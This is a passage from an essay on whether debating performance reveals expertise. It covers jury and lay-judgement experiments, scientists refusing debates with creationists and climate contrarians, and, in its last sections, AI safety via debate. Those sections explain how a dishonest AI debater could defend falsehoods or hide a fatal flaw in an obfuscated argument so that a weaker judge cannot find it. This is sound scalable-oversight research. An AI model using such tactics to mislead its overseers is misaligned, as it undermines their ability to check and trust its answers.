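However, participants did better with reasons only on easy problems. On hard problems, they earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 cents without them. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were too hard for most people to follow, or that the experts accused each other of lying. Many participants could presumably see that an argument about an easy problem was sound, so they had direct justification for believing it. If the way the experts argued had also revealed which one was honest, participants should have earned more on hard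 problems too. This is evidence against relying on argumentative performance when laypeople cannot assess the arguments themselves, which is when they most need such a cue.

The experiment is only a partial test of Goldman's proposal, because both experts had seen the correct answer and neither was necessarily good at mathematics. An honest expert might have known that the answer was "b" without being able to explain why. A toxicologist who understands why a study is sound should be better able to defend it. The participants judging the experts were also trying to find out who was lying, whereas opposing experts in a trial may both believe what they say.

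Competing answers helped somewhat on hard problems, raising earnings from 2 to 13 cents. In an earlier article, Boudreau and McCubbins found that participants did better when both experts told the truth. Participants seemed to assume that two opponents who gave the same answer were both being honest, and they were usually right. A juror can likewise rely on a point that both experts accept.

Penalties for lying helped participants on hard problems far more than experts' reasons did. Eleven people usually answered each problem, so a dishonest expert could make at most $5.50 by misleading them all. A $15 penalty made lying unprofitable however many people believed the expert. Participants could therefore trust the experts without judging their arguments. Even a $1 penalty raised earnings on hard problems to 36 cents, although an expert could still make more than $1 from a successful lie.

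The figures for a 50% chance of a check are harder to interpret. Estimated earnings on hard problems rise from −9 cents without a penalty to 43 cents with a $1 penalty, then fall to 14 cents with a $2 penalty, which makes little sense. These estimates probably depend a lot on which problems and experts participants happened to get.

Boudreau and McCubbins compare the penalties to the punishment for perjury and the loss of an expert's reputation, and the checks to cross-examination. But the experimenter knew the correct answers, whereas a cross-examining lawyer doesn't know whether PCBs caused Bob's cancer. Nor does an expert commit perjury by sincerely giving a mistaken opinion. The experiment is good evidence that laypeople benefit when lying is penalized or somebody can reliably correct false statements, but it doesn't show that courts meet either condition when experts give scientific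 opinions.

### A good study, a bad study and 32 mock juries

Psychologists who study cross-examination ask whether it makes jurors sensitive to the quality of an expert's research or only sceptical of experts. Sensitive jurors lose trust in an expert only if the research is flawed, while sceptical jurors lose trust whether it is flawed or sound, so they get no better at choosing between opposing experts.

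Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested this with 192 students in juries of six. The students heard recorded testimony about a man who blamed his colon cancer on PCBs at work. One expert described a rat study that had found a link between PCBs and cancer, and the other described one that hadn't.

One of the studies was much better than the other because it had a comparison group, gave the rats PCBs in a realistic way, and had passed peer review. The weaker study met none of these standards. Salerno and colleagues gave the experts similar credentials and fees, and varied which side had the better study and which actor presented it. Jurors therefore couldn't identify the stronger expert from his qualifications or manner.

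A lawyer questioned both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for each side. Half of the juries also heard him expose the faults in the weaker study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after discussing the case.

| | Stronger expert, before | Stronger expert, after | Weaker expert, before | Weaker expert, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
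| Lawyer exposed the weaker study's faults | 4.52 | 5.07 | 4.45 | 3.52 |
| Lawyer asked only about credentials, fees and past testimony | 4.64 | 4.76 | 4.88 | 4.36 |

Jurors who had just heard a lawyer explain the faults in the weaker expert's study still rated the two experts almost equally. After discussion, they trusted the weaker expert less and the stronger one more. They had become more sensitive to the difference in quality, whereas scepticism would have lowered both ratings. Other jurors may have helped them see why the faults mattered.

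Salerno and colleagues also measured which verdict each juror favoured and how confidently, on a scale from 1 (certain of the weaker expert's side) to 22 (certain of the stronger expert's side). Before discussion, the average was 16.28 for jurors who had heard about the faults and 15.27 for those who hadn't, both well above the midpoint of 11.5. Brewer expects laypeople to do no better than chance when experts have matching credentials, as these did, but individual jurors did better. They also had a reason that Brewer should accept. One juror remarked during the discussion that an expert's study had no comparison group and had used larger doses than the workers received.

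It is less clear how much the cross-examination improved the jurors' verdicts. According to Salerno and colleagues, discussion made jurors more accurate when the lawyer had exposed the study's faults. When he hadn't, discussion may have reduced accuracy among the jurors who least enjoy thinking hard, though this result could be due to chance (p = 0.058). Yet the simple averages rose by about the same amount in both conditions, to 17.51 and 16.52.

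The juries' verdicts were less encouraging than the individual scores. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the side with the stronger expert. The others agreed on the wrong side or couldn't reach a unanimous verdict within half an hour.

These jurors hardly discussed demeanour, which Brewer fears jurors fall back on. Of their 1,642 comments about the experts, 80% concerned the content of the testimony, and only 30 mentioned an expert's personality or way of speaking. However, people may be influenced by a speaker's manner without mentioning it. Comments about credentials and fees were more common, and juries that made a larger share of comments unrelated to the science were somewhat more likely to reach the right verdict. The evidence for this link is weak, since the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Salerno and colleagues think that jurors who already favoured the stronger expert used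 such comments to persuade the rest.

The experiment made the jurors' task easier in two ways. First, most people can understand why a study needs a comparison group, whereas a real dispute may depend on a fault that only a statistician would notice. Second, nobody attacked the content of the better study. In a real trial, the opposing lawyer would look for something to criticise, and might object that results from rats may not apply to people. That objection applies equally to both studies, but a juror who heard it raised against only one might not realise this. The experiment therefore shows that laypeople can use an accurate cross-examination, but it did not test whether they can resist a misleading one.

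### Letting the experts answer each other

Some reformers would rather give courts a neutral expert than ask laypeople to choose between two partisan ones. *Judicial strategies for reviewing conflicting expert evidence* argues that experts appointed by the court have significant advantages over experts hired by each side. Dillon proposes a permanent office of scientists within the federal courts, who would decide some scientific questions before trial and testify at trial. Both approaches reduce the need to judge who argues better, but a court with only one expert might never hear a good objection to that expert's view.

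Australian courts often keep both experts but change how they argue, using a procedure called concurrent evidence. The experts usually meet before the hearing and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. They then testify side by side. The judge takes them through the disputed points one at a time, and the experts can question each other and comment on each other's answers.

Having opposing experts testify together after preparing a joint statement could make argumentative performance a better guide to expertise. A toxicologist is more likely than a lawyer to notice when another toxicologist has avoided a technical question, and she can say so at once. The experts have to answer the same questions, so neither looks worse just because he faced a more skilful cross-examiner. The joint statement also keeps an expert from losing credibility for an honest concession, because both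 have already recorded what they accept.

The procedure leaves some advantages that have nothing to do with knowledge. An assertive expert may talk over a hesitant one, and each side still chooses its own witness. The exchange may also become too technical for a layperson to follow. The experts in Boudreau and McCubbins's study could also answer each other directly, but their exchanges didn't help participants with hard problems. Unlike those participants, a judge can stop the experts and ask for an explanation, but she has to recognise when she needs one.

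Asking judges and lawyers whether they like concurrent evidence can't show that it leads to more accurate decisions, because they rarely learn which expert was right. Researchers could run a more informative test with a case like the one about colon cancer, where they know which study is better. They could have the same two experts argue in both formats, let the weaker side attack the better study too, and compare how often listeners side with the stronger expert.

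## Why scientists decline public debates with creationists and climate contrarians

Many biologists refuse to debate creationists, and some climate researchers are wary of debating contrarians, who reject or play down mainstream findings on climate change. Courts can make opposing experts answer each other, but public debates are voluntary. If a scientist refuses, the novice has no exchange to watch and may wonder whether the scientist had no answers.

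In *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994), Eugenie Scott gave detailed reasons for declining debates with creationists. She led the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, and had turned down every invitation to a formal debate. She wrote that these events usually had religious sponsors, who filled the hall with the creationist's supporters. Her title refers to the Harlem Globetrotters, a basketball team that entertained crowds by making fools of a weaker side. Nobody paid attention to the weaker side's good shots, and Scott thought scientists played much the same part as that side in creationist debates.

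The Christian Post's *Richard Dawkins Explains Why He Doesn't Debate Young Earth Creationists* quotes the biologist as saying that creationists have won as soon as a scientist agrees to debate, because they want "the oxygen of respectability". Dawkins credits this point to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould.

Gould also objected to the format. Shermer, in *Then a Miracle Occurs*, quotes him as calling debate an art of winning arguments, not of discovering truth. Gould said one of its rules is never to say anything positive about your own position, because your opponent can attack it. He thought he could tie with creationists in a debate but not beat them. But the creationists did terribly in a trial in Arkansas, because they had to answer direct questions about the evidence for their own beliefs.

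Dawkins's objection would apply even if scientists won every debate. Gould's is a stronger reason to doubt argumentative performance as a cue, because he expected people who were wrong to debate at least as well as he did. But he objected to speeches rather than all exchanges, since he thought questioning in court had exposed the same opponents.

### Forty claims and six corrections

A speaker can make a false claim faster than anybody can correct it. In Scott's example, a creationist needs only one sentence to say that Gould himself denied that the fossil record supports gradual evolution. The biologist then has to explain that Gould was writing about how fast species change, not whether they do, and that a claim isn't true just because a famous scientist makes it.

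Suppose each speaker has ten minutes, and a false claim takes 15 seconds to make and 90 seconds to correct. The creationist makes 40 claims. The biologist has time to correct six of them and no time to present her own evidence. A listener who counts unanswered points will find 34 for the creationist and none for the biologist, and will side with the creationist. The biologist would need an hour to correct all 40 claims. Giving both speakers twenty minutes widens the gap, because the creationist can then make 80 claims and the biologist can correct only 13, leaving 67 unanswered.

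Scott named this tactic the "Gish gallop", after Duane Gish of the Institute for Creation Research (ICR). Gish also taught others to debate. According to NCSE's *Winning the Creation Debate* (2004), the ICR sold six videotapes based on a workshop he gave, including one on preparing for a debate and one on choosing the subject.

A listener can learn almost nothing about what the biologist knows from the number of unanswered claims. A colleague who could correct only ten of the 40 claims would also run out of time after correcting six. The two would get the same score, so a listener could not use it to tell which of them knows more.

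The biologist's six corrections could be much better evidence if she didn't choose which claims to correct. Suppose a neutral chair draws six of the 40 claims at random, and the biologist refutes them all. If half of the 40 were sound, the chance of drawing six unsound ones would be only about 1%, so a listener could reasonably distrust the other 34 as well. If the biologist picks the six herself, the listener learns only that at least six claims were unsound. Either way, the listener has to be able to tell that the refutations succeed, which is easier if the creationist cannot defend the claims when the chair asks him to.

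Scott proposed a different remedy: having the speakers take one narrow topic at a time. The creationist speaks for ten minutes, the biologist replies for five, and the creationist has two more to respond. They then swap roles for the next topic. If each correction takes 90 seconds, the biologist can still correct only three claims. But if the creationist has only five claims about intermediate fossils, for example, the biologist leaves two unanswered instead of 34. Scott was also willing to appear with creationists on radio and television, where she could interrupt and ask what their claims implied.

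### A vote on global warming

In March 2007, Intelligence Squared U.S. held a debate in New York on the motion "Global warming is not a crisis". The novelist Michael Crichton, the meteorologist Richard Lindzen and the biogeographer Philip Stott spoke for the motion. The climate scientists Gavin Schmidt, Brenda Ekwurzel and Richard Somerville spoke against it. The audience voted before and after the debate, and *The East Side Debate*, a blog post, gives the exact percentages. The hall had 258 seats, according to May (2021). With at most 258 voters, the percentages are only possible if 164 people voted before the debate and 225 voted after it. The numbers in brackets are calculated from these totals.

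| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| For the motion (not a crisis) | 29.88% (49) | 46.22% (104) |
| Against the motion (a crisis) | 57.32% (94) | 42.22% (95) |
| Undecided | 12.80% (21) | 11.56% (26) |

The motion gained 16 percentage points, but at least 61 people voted only at the end. If all 164 early voters had voted the same way again, 55 of those 61 would have had to support the motion to produce the whole change. That seems unlikely, so the debate probably changed some minds, though perhaps fewer than the percentages suggest.

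The vote also didn't measure whether people believed in global warming. Antle (2007), in *Standing the Heat*, reports that both sides mostly agreed that the planet was warming and that human activity could affect the climate. They disagreed about the consequences and what to do about them. A listener could have thought Schmidt knew the most climate science and still decided "crisis" was too strong a word. To test whether performance reveals expertise, organisers would have to ask the audience which speaker knew more and compare the answers with an independent measure of knowledge.

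Schmidt thought his side lost because it had been dull. He wrote on the blog RealClimate (2007) that the audience seemed more convinced by Crichton and Stott's entertaining stories, and he described Crichton as extremely polished. His explanation fits the evidence that listeners reward a fluent speaker, though a losing speaker has an obvious reason to blame the other side's charm. Antle, an editor at *The American Spectator*, thought the result might explain why people who warn about global warming seem so eager to avoid debates.

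Online polls are even less informative. On the morning of the debate, before it began, a reader of Schmidt's *Global Warming debate* (2007) reported a poll in which about 55% said global warming was not a crisis and 42% said it was. Schmidt replied that people could vote more than once, so such polls mostly measured how much spare time each side's supporters had.

### The case for taking part

Scientists have long disagreed about whether to accept these invitations. NCSE's *Creation-Evolution Debates* (1982) found many active opponents of creationism on both sides. Michael Shermer, of the Skeptics Society, says he debated the creationist Kent Hovind in 2004 to reach the "fence sitters", who might accept a bad explanation if nobody offered them a better one. He thought the rest of the audience were either believers, who would never change their minds, or sceptics, who already agreed with him.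 He also reasoned that creationists would find somebody to debate unless every scientist refused.

More than 500 people came to the debate. Shermer estimates that nine in ten raised their hands when he asked who believed in God, and he later says that nine in ten came only to cheer for their team. But people can believe in God and accept evolution, as Shermer told the same audience tens of millions of American Christians do, so more of the audience may have been undecided than he thought.

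Shermer says he pointed out at least six times that Hovind had offered no evidence for creationism. Two atheists who watched the debate nevertheless wrote that he had never made the point, and that Hovind had clearly won. If his account is accurate, even listeners who agreed with him missed his main argument.

Ten years later, Bill Nye, an engineer known for his children's science programmes, debated the creationist Ken Ham. By his own account, quoted in Windypundit's *How Bill Nye Debates Creationism* (2014), Nye prepared by flying to California, where Scott and her staff taught him in great detail what to do, and by having lunch with Shermer and another experienced debater. Hart (2016) wrote in a master's thesis on creationist debates that it was too early to tell whether the event had changed public opinion. For a novice, Nye's preparation raises the same difficulty as a company spokesman's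 coaching.

The NESS (2009), a sceptics' site, advises against public debates unless the speaker is confident in their debating skills and their knowledge of both evolution and creationist arguments. This advice would exclude many excellent biologists. If scientists follow it, the ones the public sees in debates will be good debaters but not necessarily the best experts.

### Leaving a science denier unanswered

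In research reported in Scientific American, Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested how audiences react when nobody answers a science denier. They ran six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States, five about vaccination and one about climate change. Every participant heard or read an interview with a denier, who in one version demanded that a vaccine be 100% safe.

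Each participant then received one of four continuations at random. In one, nobody replied. In the others, an advocate for science gave facts about the topic, such as the vaccine's safety record, or exposed the denier's technique, or did both. To expose the technique, the advocate might say that the denier expected the impossible, because no medical product is completely safe. Before and after the debate, participants reported their attitudes towards vaccination or climate action and whether they intended to act.

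On average, the debates lowered attitudes by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.32) and intentions by about a fifth (g = −0.21). The table shows how much each kind of reply reduced these effects, again in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Attitudes | Intentions |
|---|---|---|
| An advocate replied, compared with no reply | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| The advocate gave facts, compared with no facts | 0.21 | 0.33 |
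| The advocate exposed the technique, compared with not doing so | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| The advocate did both, compared with only one | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The last row's differences may be due to chance. Replies seemed to help most among the people the denier influenced most, who were American conservatives and those with little confidence in vaccines, but these comparisons were exploratory. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replying made matters worse. The five later experiments repeated the first with other samples and in writing. Their results were broadly similar, except that the denier did not reduce people's intentions to act on climate change.

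These are good reasons for a scientist to reply if the denier will speak anyway. But in five of the six experiments, the debate still did some harm overall when an advocate was present, and Schmid and Betsch say it is better to refuse if this will cancel the event. Suppose an unanswered denier lowers support for vaccination by ten points per listener and an answered one by four. If the scientist's refusal has more than a 60% chance of cancelling the debate, she does less harm by refusing. Her name may also attract a larger audience. If 100 people would listen to the denier alone and 300 to a debate with her, the total loss is 1,000 points without her and 1,200 with her.

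The advocates had an easier task than a scientist on a stage. In one published exchange, the denier complained only about safety, so the advocate didn't have to answer 40 claims, and he had more words to reply than the denier had to complain. Exposing a technique may also annoy a live audience. A reader's comment on RealClimate quotes Schmidt as saying that people in New York didn't like hearing that an argument was meant to fool them.

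Schmid and Betsch's results do not show that listeners used the speakers' performance to judge expertise. Three experiments measured how persuasive the speakers seemed or how strong their arguments were, but neither rating explained why replies helped. Participants may have learned something about vaccines instead. The researchers measured opinions straight after the debate, so the effects may not last.

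### What a refusal tells the novice

In 2009, Dawkins declined to debate Stephen Meyer, who argues that living things show signs of an intelligent designer. Dawkins said creationists had no serious scientific case and that a debate would give them respectability. Meyer's website reported this under the title *Dawkins Dodges Meyer, Won't Debate Evolution vs. Design* (2009) and called Dawkins's answer "weak sauce". Scott answered such accusations with "So what?" She thought few people would hear them and that losing a debate would do more harm.

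The vaccine scientist Peter Hotez faced the same choice in 2023 and declined to debate Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a critic of vaccines who was then running for president, on Joe Rogan's podcast. Kennedy already had a national audience, so Hotez had less respectability to withhold than Dawkins did, but the time problem was just as serious. That July, NCSE noted a *Los Angeles Times* column that argued against such debates and quoted Scott on the Gish gallop.

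A novice cannot tell from a refusal alone whether a scientist has good answers. How much it should lower her confidence depends on how often people with good answers refuse. Suppose that 90% of people with nothing to say would decline a debate. If 80% of people with good answers would also decline, for reasons like Scott's, a novice who began with even odds should lower her confidence that the scientist has good answers only from 50% to 47%. But if she assumes that just 10% of people with good answers would decline, her confidence will fall to 10%. Scientists can therefore make their refusals less damaging by publicly explaining their policy, but only if the novice believes them, and somebody with nothing to say can give the same explanation.

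People on both sides draw conclusions from refusals. Scott reports that the ICR refused whenever anyone offered it her format of short turns on narrow topics, which she took as a sign that it had a lot to lose. Dawkins was more charitable about three religious leaders who had declined to let him interview them for a documentary. Evangelicals Now's *Response to Dawkins on the cutting-room floor* (2007) quotes his reply, in which he said they had declined "doubtless for good reasons".

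Scott's inference is a little awkward for someone who declined every formal debate herself. It is more defensible if the novice considers which exchanges each side accepts. Scott avoided long speeches but agreed to radio discussions in which her opponents could question her. The ICR, on her account, accepted long speeches and refused short exchanges. The novice has more reason to suspect someone who avoids only the formats in which they can be pressed for an answer than someone who avoids only long speeches. She can check which formats each side accepts without knowing any biology, though she should hear the ICR's reasons as well as Scott's.

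### An invitation as evidence

*Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (Levy, 2019) gives a philosophical version of Dawkins's worry. No-platforming means preventing someone from speaking at a venue because of their views. Levy argues that an invitation to speak is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how somebody formed a belief rather than about the belief's subject. For example, a man who finds the case for flying to Las Vegas compelling should trust his judgement less when he remembers that he is drunk. A university's invitation suggests that a speaker is competent and sincere, while someone on a soapbox in Hyde Park lacks this support because nobody else invited him.

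Levy thinks that a better argument from the other side cannot cancel the evidence provided by a university's invitation to speak. Even if a scientist refutes everything a contrarian says about the climate, the university has still judged the contrarian worth hearing. Only facts about the invitation can weaken this evidence, such as a large donation from the speaker to the university, and a novice may be able to discover them.

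An invitation to a debate should count for less than an invitation to lecture, because the organiser has to find somebody for each side. Suppose 97 of a field's 100 researchers accept a theory. An organiser who wants a debate has to invite one of the three who reject it, or someone from outside the field, so the invitation is little evidence that the speaker's view is credible. Levy allows for this when he says that the strength of the evidence depends partly on how people think the venue selects its speakers. But the audience, like a jury, sees one person on each side and may not know how the field is split. A reader of Schmidt's blog suggested that a correctly balanced climate debate would have two or three contrarians against 2,000 climatologists.

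Speakers can also use a refusal as evidence in their favour. In the comments on Levy's essay, a reader objected that people turned away by a venue often present themselves as censored truth-tellers. Levy agreed that this was a real risk, but pointed out that creationists had sought debates with famous scientists just to be able to say they had taken part. He thought that whether a refusal or a debate did more for a speaker's legitimacy was partly an empirical question, and that the answer might differ from issue to issue. Peters and Nottelmann (2021), in *Weighing the costs*, likewise treat no-platforming as a dilemma, with considerations about knowledge on both sides.

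*Not up for debate* calls an issue epistemically settled if only one side has the support of empirical evidence and cogent arguments. A scientist who knows that an issue is settled in this sense has good reason not to treat it as open. But a novice may be unable to tell whether it is settled, and if scientists refuse to discuss it, she has to find out in other ways, such as by checking how many experts agree.

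Refusing to debate someone also does not prevent him from speaking. Scott's and Dawkins's opponents could still lecture, and the refusals withheld only the credibility that a scientist's presence would have added.

### Answering in writing

A scientist can decline a public debate and still answer the arguments in writing. Skeptical Science reports that after Lindzen gave a talk at the House of Commons, a team of British climate experts published a critique in which they agreed with some of his points and identified serious inaccuracies in others. Curry (2012), in *Lindzen et al*, describes an exchange in *The New York Review of Books* in which the economist William Nordhaus criticised a newspaper article by climate sceptics. Three of the sceptics, including Lindzen, responded, and Nordhaus replied.

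In writing, the biologist can take the hour she needs to correct 40 claims. Readers can look back at a claim to check whether the correction answers it, without being swayed by a speaker's voice or quick slides. But they have to spend time reading the corrections, and those who stop after six are in much the same position as the audience in the hall.

A novice also learns less about the individual writers from written answers, because they may have had help. Written answers are therefore better evidence of whether a side can answer its critics than of what any one person knows. That may be enough for a novice who wonders why a scientist refused to debate. She can pick six of the contrarian's claims at random, look up the published replies, and check whether he has answered those replies.

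## What winning shows when the debaters are AI systems

A biologist who debates a creationist usually knows more biology, so the audience has a difference in knowledge to detect. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a kind of debate without this difference, in which two equally capable AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and developers train both systems to win more often.

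Developers already train AI models partly by asking people to rate what the models produce. This works if people can recognise good work, even when they couldn't do it themselves. For example, most people can tell whether a robot has done a backflip. But if a long computer program has a flaw that the raters can't see, training rewards the model for work that only looks right. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be wrong too, so the first model needs a chance to reply. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't check directly.

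### The rules of the game

The two systems, Red and Blue, play a zero-sum game. Each answers the question, and they then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

In Irving and colleagues' example, two AI debaters, Red and Blue, argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Red answers Alaska and Blue answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Red objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Blue replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Red can't answer that, Blue wins, although they haven't discussed prices, flights or beaches. If both are good debaters, the result is still some evidence of how a longer debate would have ended, because each chose the arguments most likely to win.

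Unlike lawyers, Red and Blue choose what to argue for, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that telling the truth will be the best way to win, and that training will therefore produce models that give true answers. After training, a user can ask for an answer without running a debate.

### Why equal debaters change the inference

Goldman's listener infers greater expertise from a better performance, and then infers probable truth from greater expertise. The first inference fails if Red and Blue are copies of one model, with the same weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model responds). Blue may win, but it has no more expertise than Red. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equal, because a much stronger one might be able to defend falsehoods that its opponent couldn't refute.

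They compare debate with the board game Go. An amateur who watches two professionals can infer that the winner is probably the better player, even if she can't judge the moves. This closely resembles Goldman's inference. But suppose one program plays both sides from the middle of a game, and Black wins. The amateur now has some evidence that Black started from the better position, but none about who plays better.

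In a debate between copies of the same AI system, the answers take the place of the positions on the board. Winning is evidence of truth only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones. If exactly one answer is true and its defender wins 70% of the time, a judge who began with no preference should be 70% confident in the winner's answer. If true answers win only half of the debates, she learns nothing from the result, and if they win 40%, the loser's answer is more likely to be true.

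Copies also have the same gaps in their knowledge. If their training data included a fraudulent study but nothing exposing the fraud, neither copy will object when the other cites it. In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which debate between systems with identical training data reduces to a method that needs only one system.

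### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. They illustrate it with a photograph that the debaters can see but the judge can't. Each debater may reveal one pixel. Red truthfully says the picture shows a cat, and that a small rectangle contains its green eye. Blue, which claims the animal is a dog, replies that the green is a blade of grass. Red answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Blue has to make each new lie fit a picture it can't change, and each lie gives Red another chance to expose Blue.

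When people played this game informally, the honest player usually won. But Irving and Askell (2019) warn in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that this may not hold for AI systems. A judge can expose a human liar by asking both players to name as many details as they can in fifteen seconds, because people find it hard to invent details that fast.

Scott's experience with creationists suggests that lying can be easier than refuting, since a false claim may take seconds to make and minutes to correct. Irving and colleagues avoid this problem by having the judge declare a debater the winner if it refutes even one of its opponent's points, so each false claim gives the other side another chance to win.

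That rule disadvantages an honest debater whose case combines many pieces of weak evidence, one of which is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They acknowledge that people often find arguments about probability hard to judge.

Irving and colleagues say that experiments must test their central claim in each setting. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that in a game such as Go, where anyone can tell who won, the most convincing answer is always the most accurate one, and asks when this holds for other debates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives the claim some support. Models were most persuasive when defending positions that matched their beliefs, although they sometimes produced better arguments for the opposite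 side.

If the claim is false for some kind of question, training will make the models better at defending falsehoods. Even if it is true, training may not produce models that stay honest. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a model that starts lying again.

### Narrowing the dispute to one number

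Debaters can help the judge most by reducing a large disagreement to something she can check. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge is asked how many primes there are below 1,024 and has time to test only one number. The correct answer is 172. One debater, Red, answers 173 because it counted 1,003 as a prime.

Red must now say how many primes are in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and Blue picks a wrong one. Red then divides that half the same way.

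| Range in dispute | Red's count for the lower half | Red's count for the upper half | Half that Blue disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,023 | 97 | 76 | Upper |
| 512–1,023 | 38 | 38 | Upper |
| 768–1,023 | 19 | 19 | Upper |
| 896–1,023 | 8 | 11 | Upper |
| 960–1,023 | 5 | 6 | Upper |
| 992–1,023 | 2 | 4 | Lower |
| 992–1,007 | 1 | 1 | Upper |
| 1,000–1,007 | 1 | 0 | Lower |
| 1,000–1,003 | 0 | 1 | Upper |
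| 1,002–1,003 | 0 | 1 | Upper |

After ten rounds, the only number left is 1,003. Blue points out that it equals 17 × 59, and the judge checks this by multiplying. A range of a million numbers would need only about twenty rounds. If Red had said 172 and given correct counts throughout, Blue would have had no wrong count to pick and would have lost.

The judge has direct justification for rejecting Red's last claim because she checked it herself. But 173 could still be right, because Red might also have missed a prime elsewhere, cancelling out the error. To reject 173, she has to assume that a debater with the right total would have defended it with the right counts. If the last number had been prime, as Red claimed, she could have accepted Red's total only by assuming that Blue would have led her to any mistake Red had made. Her justification is therefore partly direct and partly indirect,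 and the indirect part depends on how well the debaters play, not on one knowing more than the other.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) fits this account. It reports that debate helped AI judges only under certain conditions, one of which was that they treated a critic's speeches as claims to verify rather than as testimony.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same narrowing could work for a computer program. A reviewing model claims that one function returns a wrong value. The model that wrote the program goes through the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a library (a collection of ready-made code). In the end, the two models disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the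 program.

The method needs to end in a claim that the judge can check. Irving and Askell point out that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin. But a judge may be able to check reasoning whose terms she doesn't understand. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a debater accepts that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, but denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that this is inconsistent. Irving and colleagues are unsure how reliably people can do this, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

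Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, narrowing lets a judge who can do only fairly short calculations decide any question in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an extremely long time. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Blue can always find Red's mistake.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

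Blue could expose Red's error about the primes because it could count the primes in each half itself. Debaters can't always check a claim this way. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics problems, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

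Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller primes, but finding those primes would take far too much computation. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no such factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. Its opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which. If the opponent could always tell, it could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range.

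The judge sees one debater defend a long argument while the other insists that there is a mistake somewhere in it. She would see the same thing if the argument were sound and the objector were dishonest. Checking a few steps at random helps very little when few of them are false. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is false, ten random checks have only a 1% chance of finding it, compared with about an 89% chance of finding at least one false step if 200 are false.

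Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 would cause much trouble, because the honest debater could explain that the quick test is far easier to verify than a search for factors. They found the physics arguments harder to expose. To build one, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After repeating this many times, it has either reached a claim that is true or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. It may not know which of its claims are false.

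An honest debater may also know the right answer without being able to find the flaw in its opponent's argument. A radiologist who has seen thousands of scans may recognise a tumour at once and still be unable to say where a long argument against her diagnosis goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of many things they could not prove to a layperson one step at a time. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. If an argument is longer and more fragile, a debater's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that there isn't one.

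### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. Another, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, states whether it is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. A person judges only the last claim. At each stage, the prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error if the prover got the direction right.

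Suppose the prover's conclusion depends on ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that one is false, so it can reject the conclusion without identifying the false subclaim. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate was only ten percentage points too low. If it hides a flaw the same way at the next level, the estimate there will be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains little from a flaw it can't locate.

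Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that can keep the prover's average reward low without vastly more computation. But their bound on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the prover can use only a few subclaims at each level.

There is also a proof that an honest prover can win, assuming that it can answer every subclaim correctly and that its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, these errors change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε.

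For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the prover concludes that most of them do. This conclusion changes only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so the argument has a ρ of 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most 4%, even if errors tend to occur together. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single error is enough to change the conclusion, so ρ is 50 and the chance could be as high as 50%.

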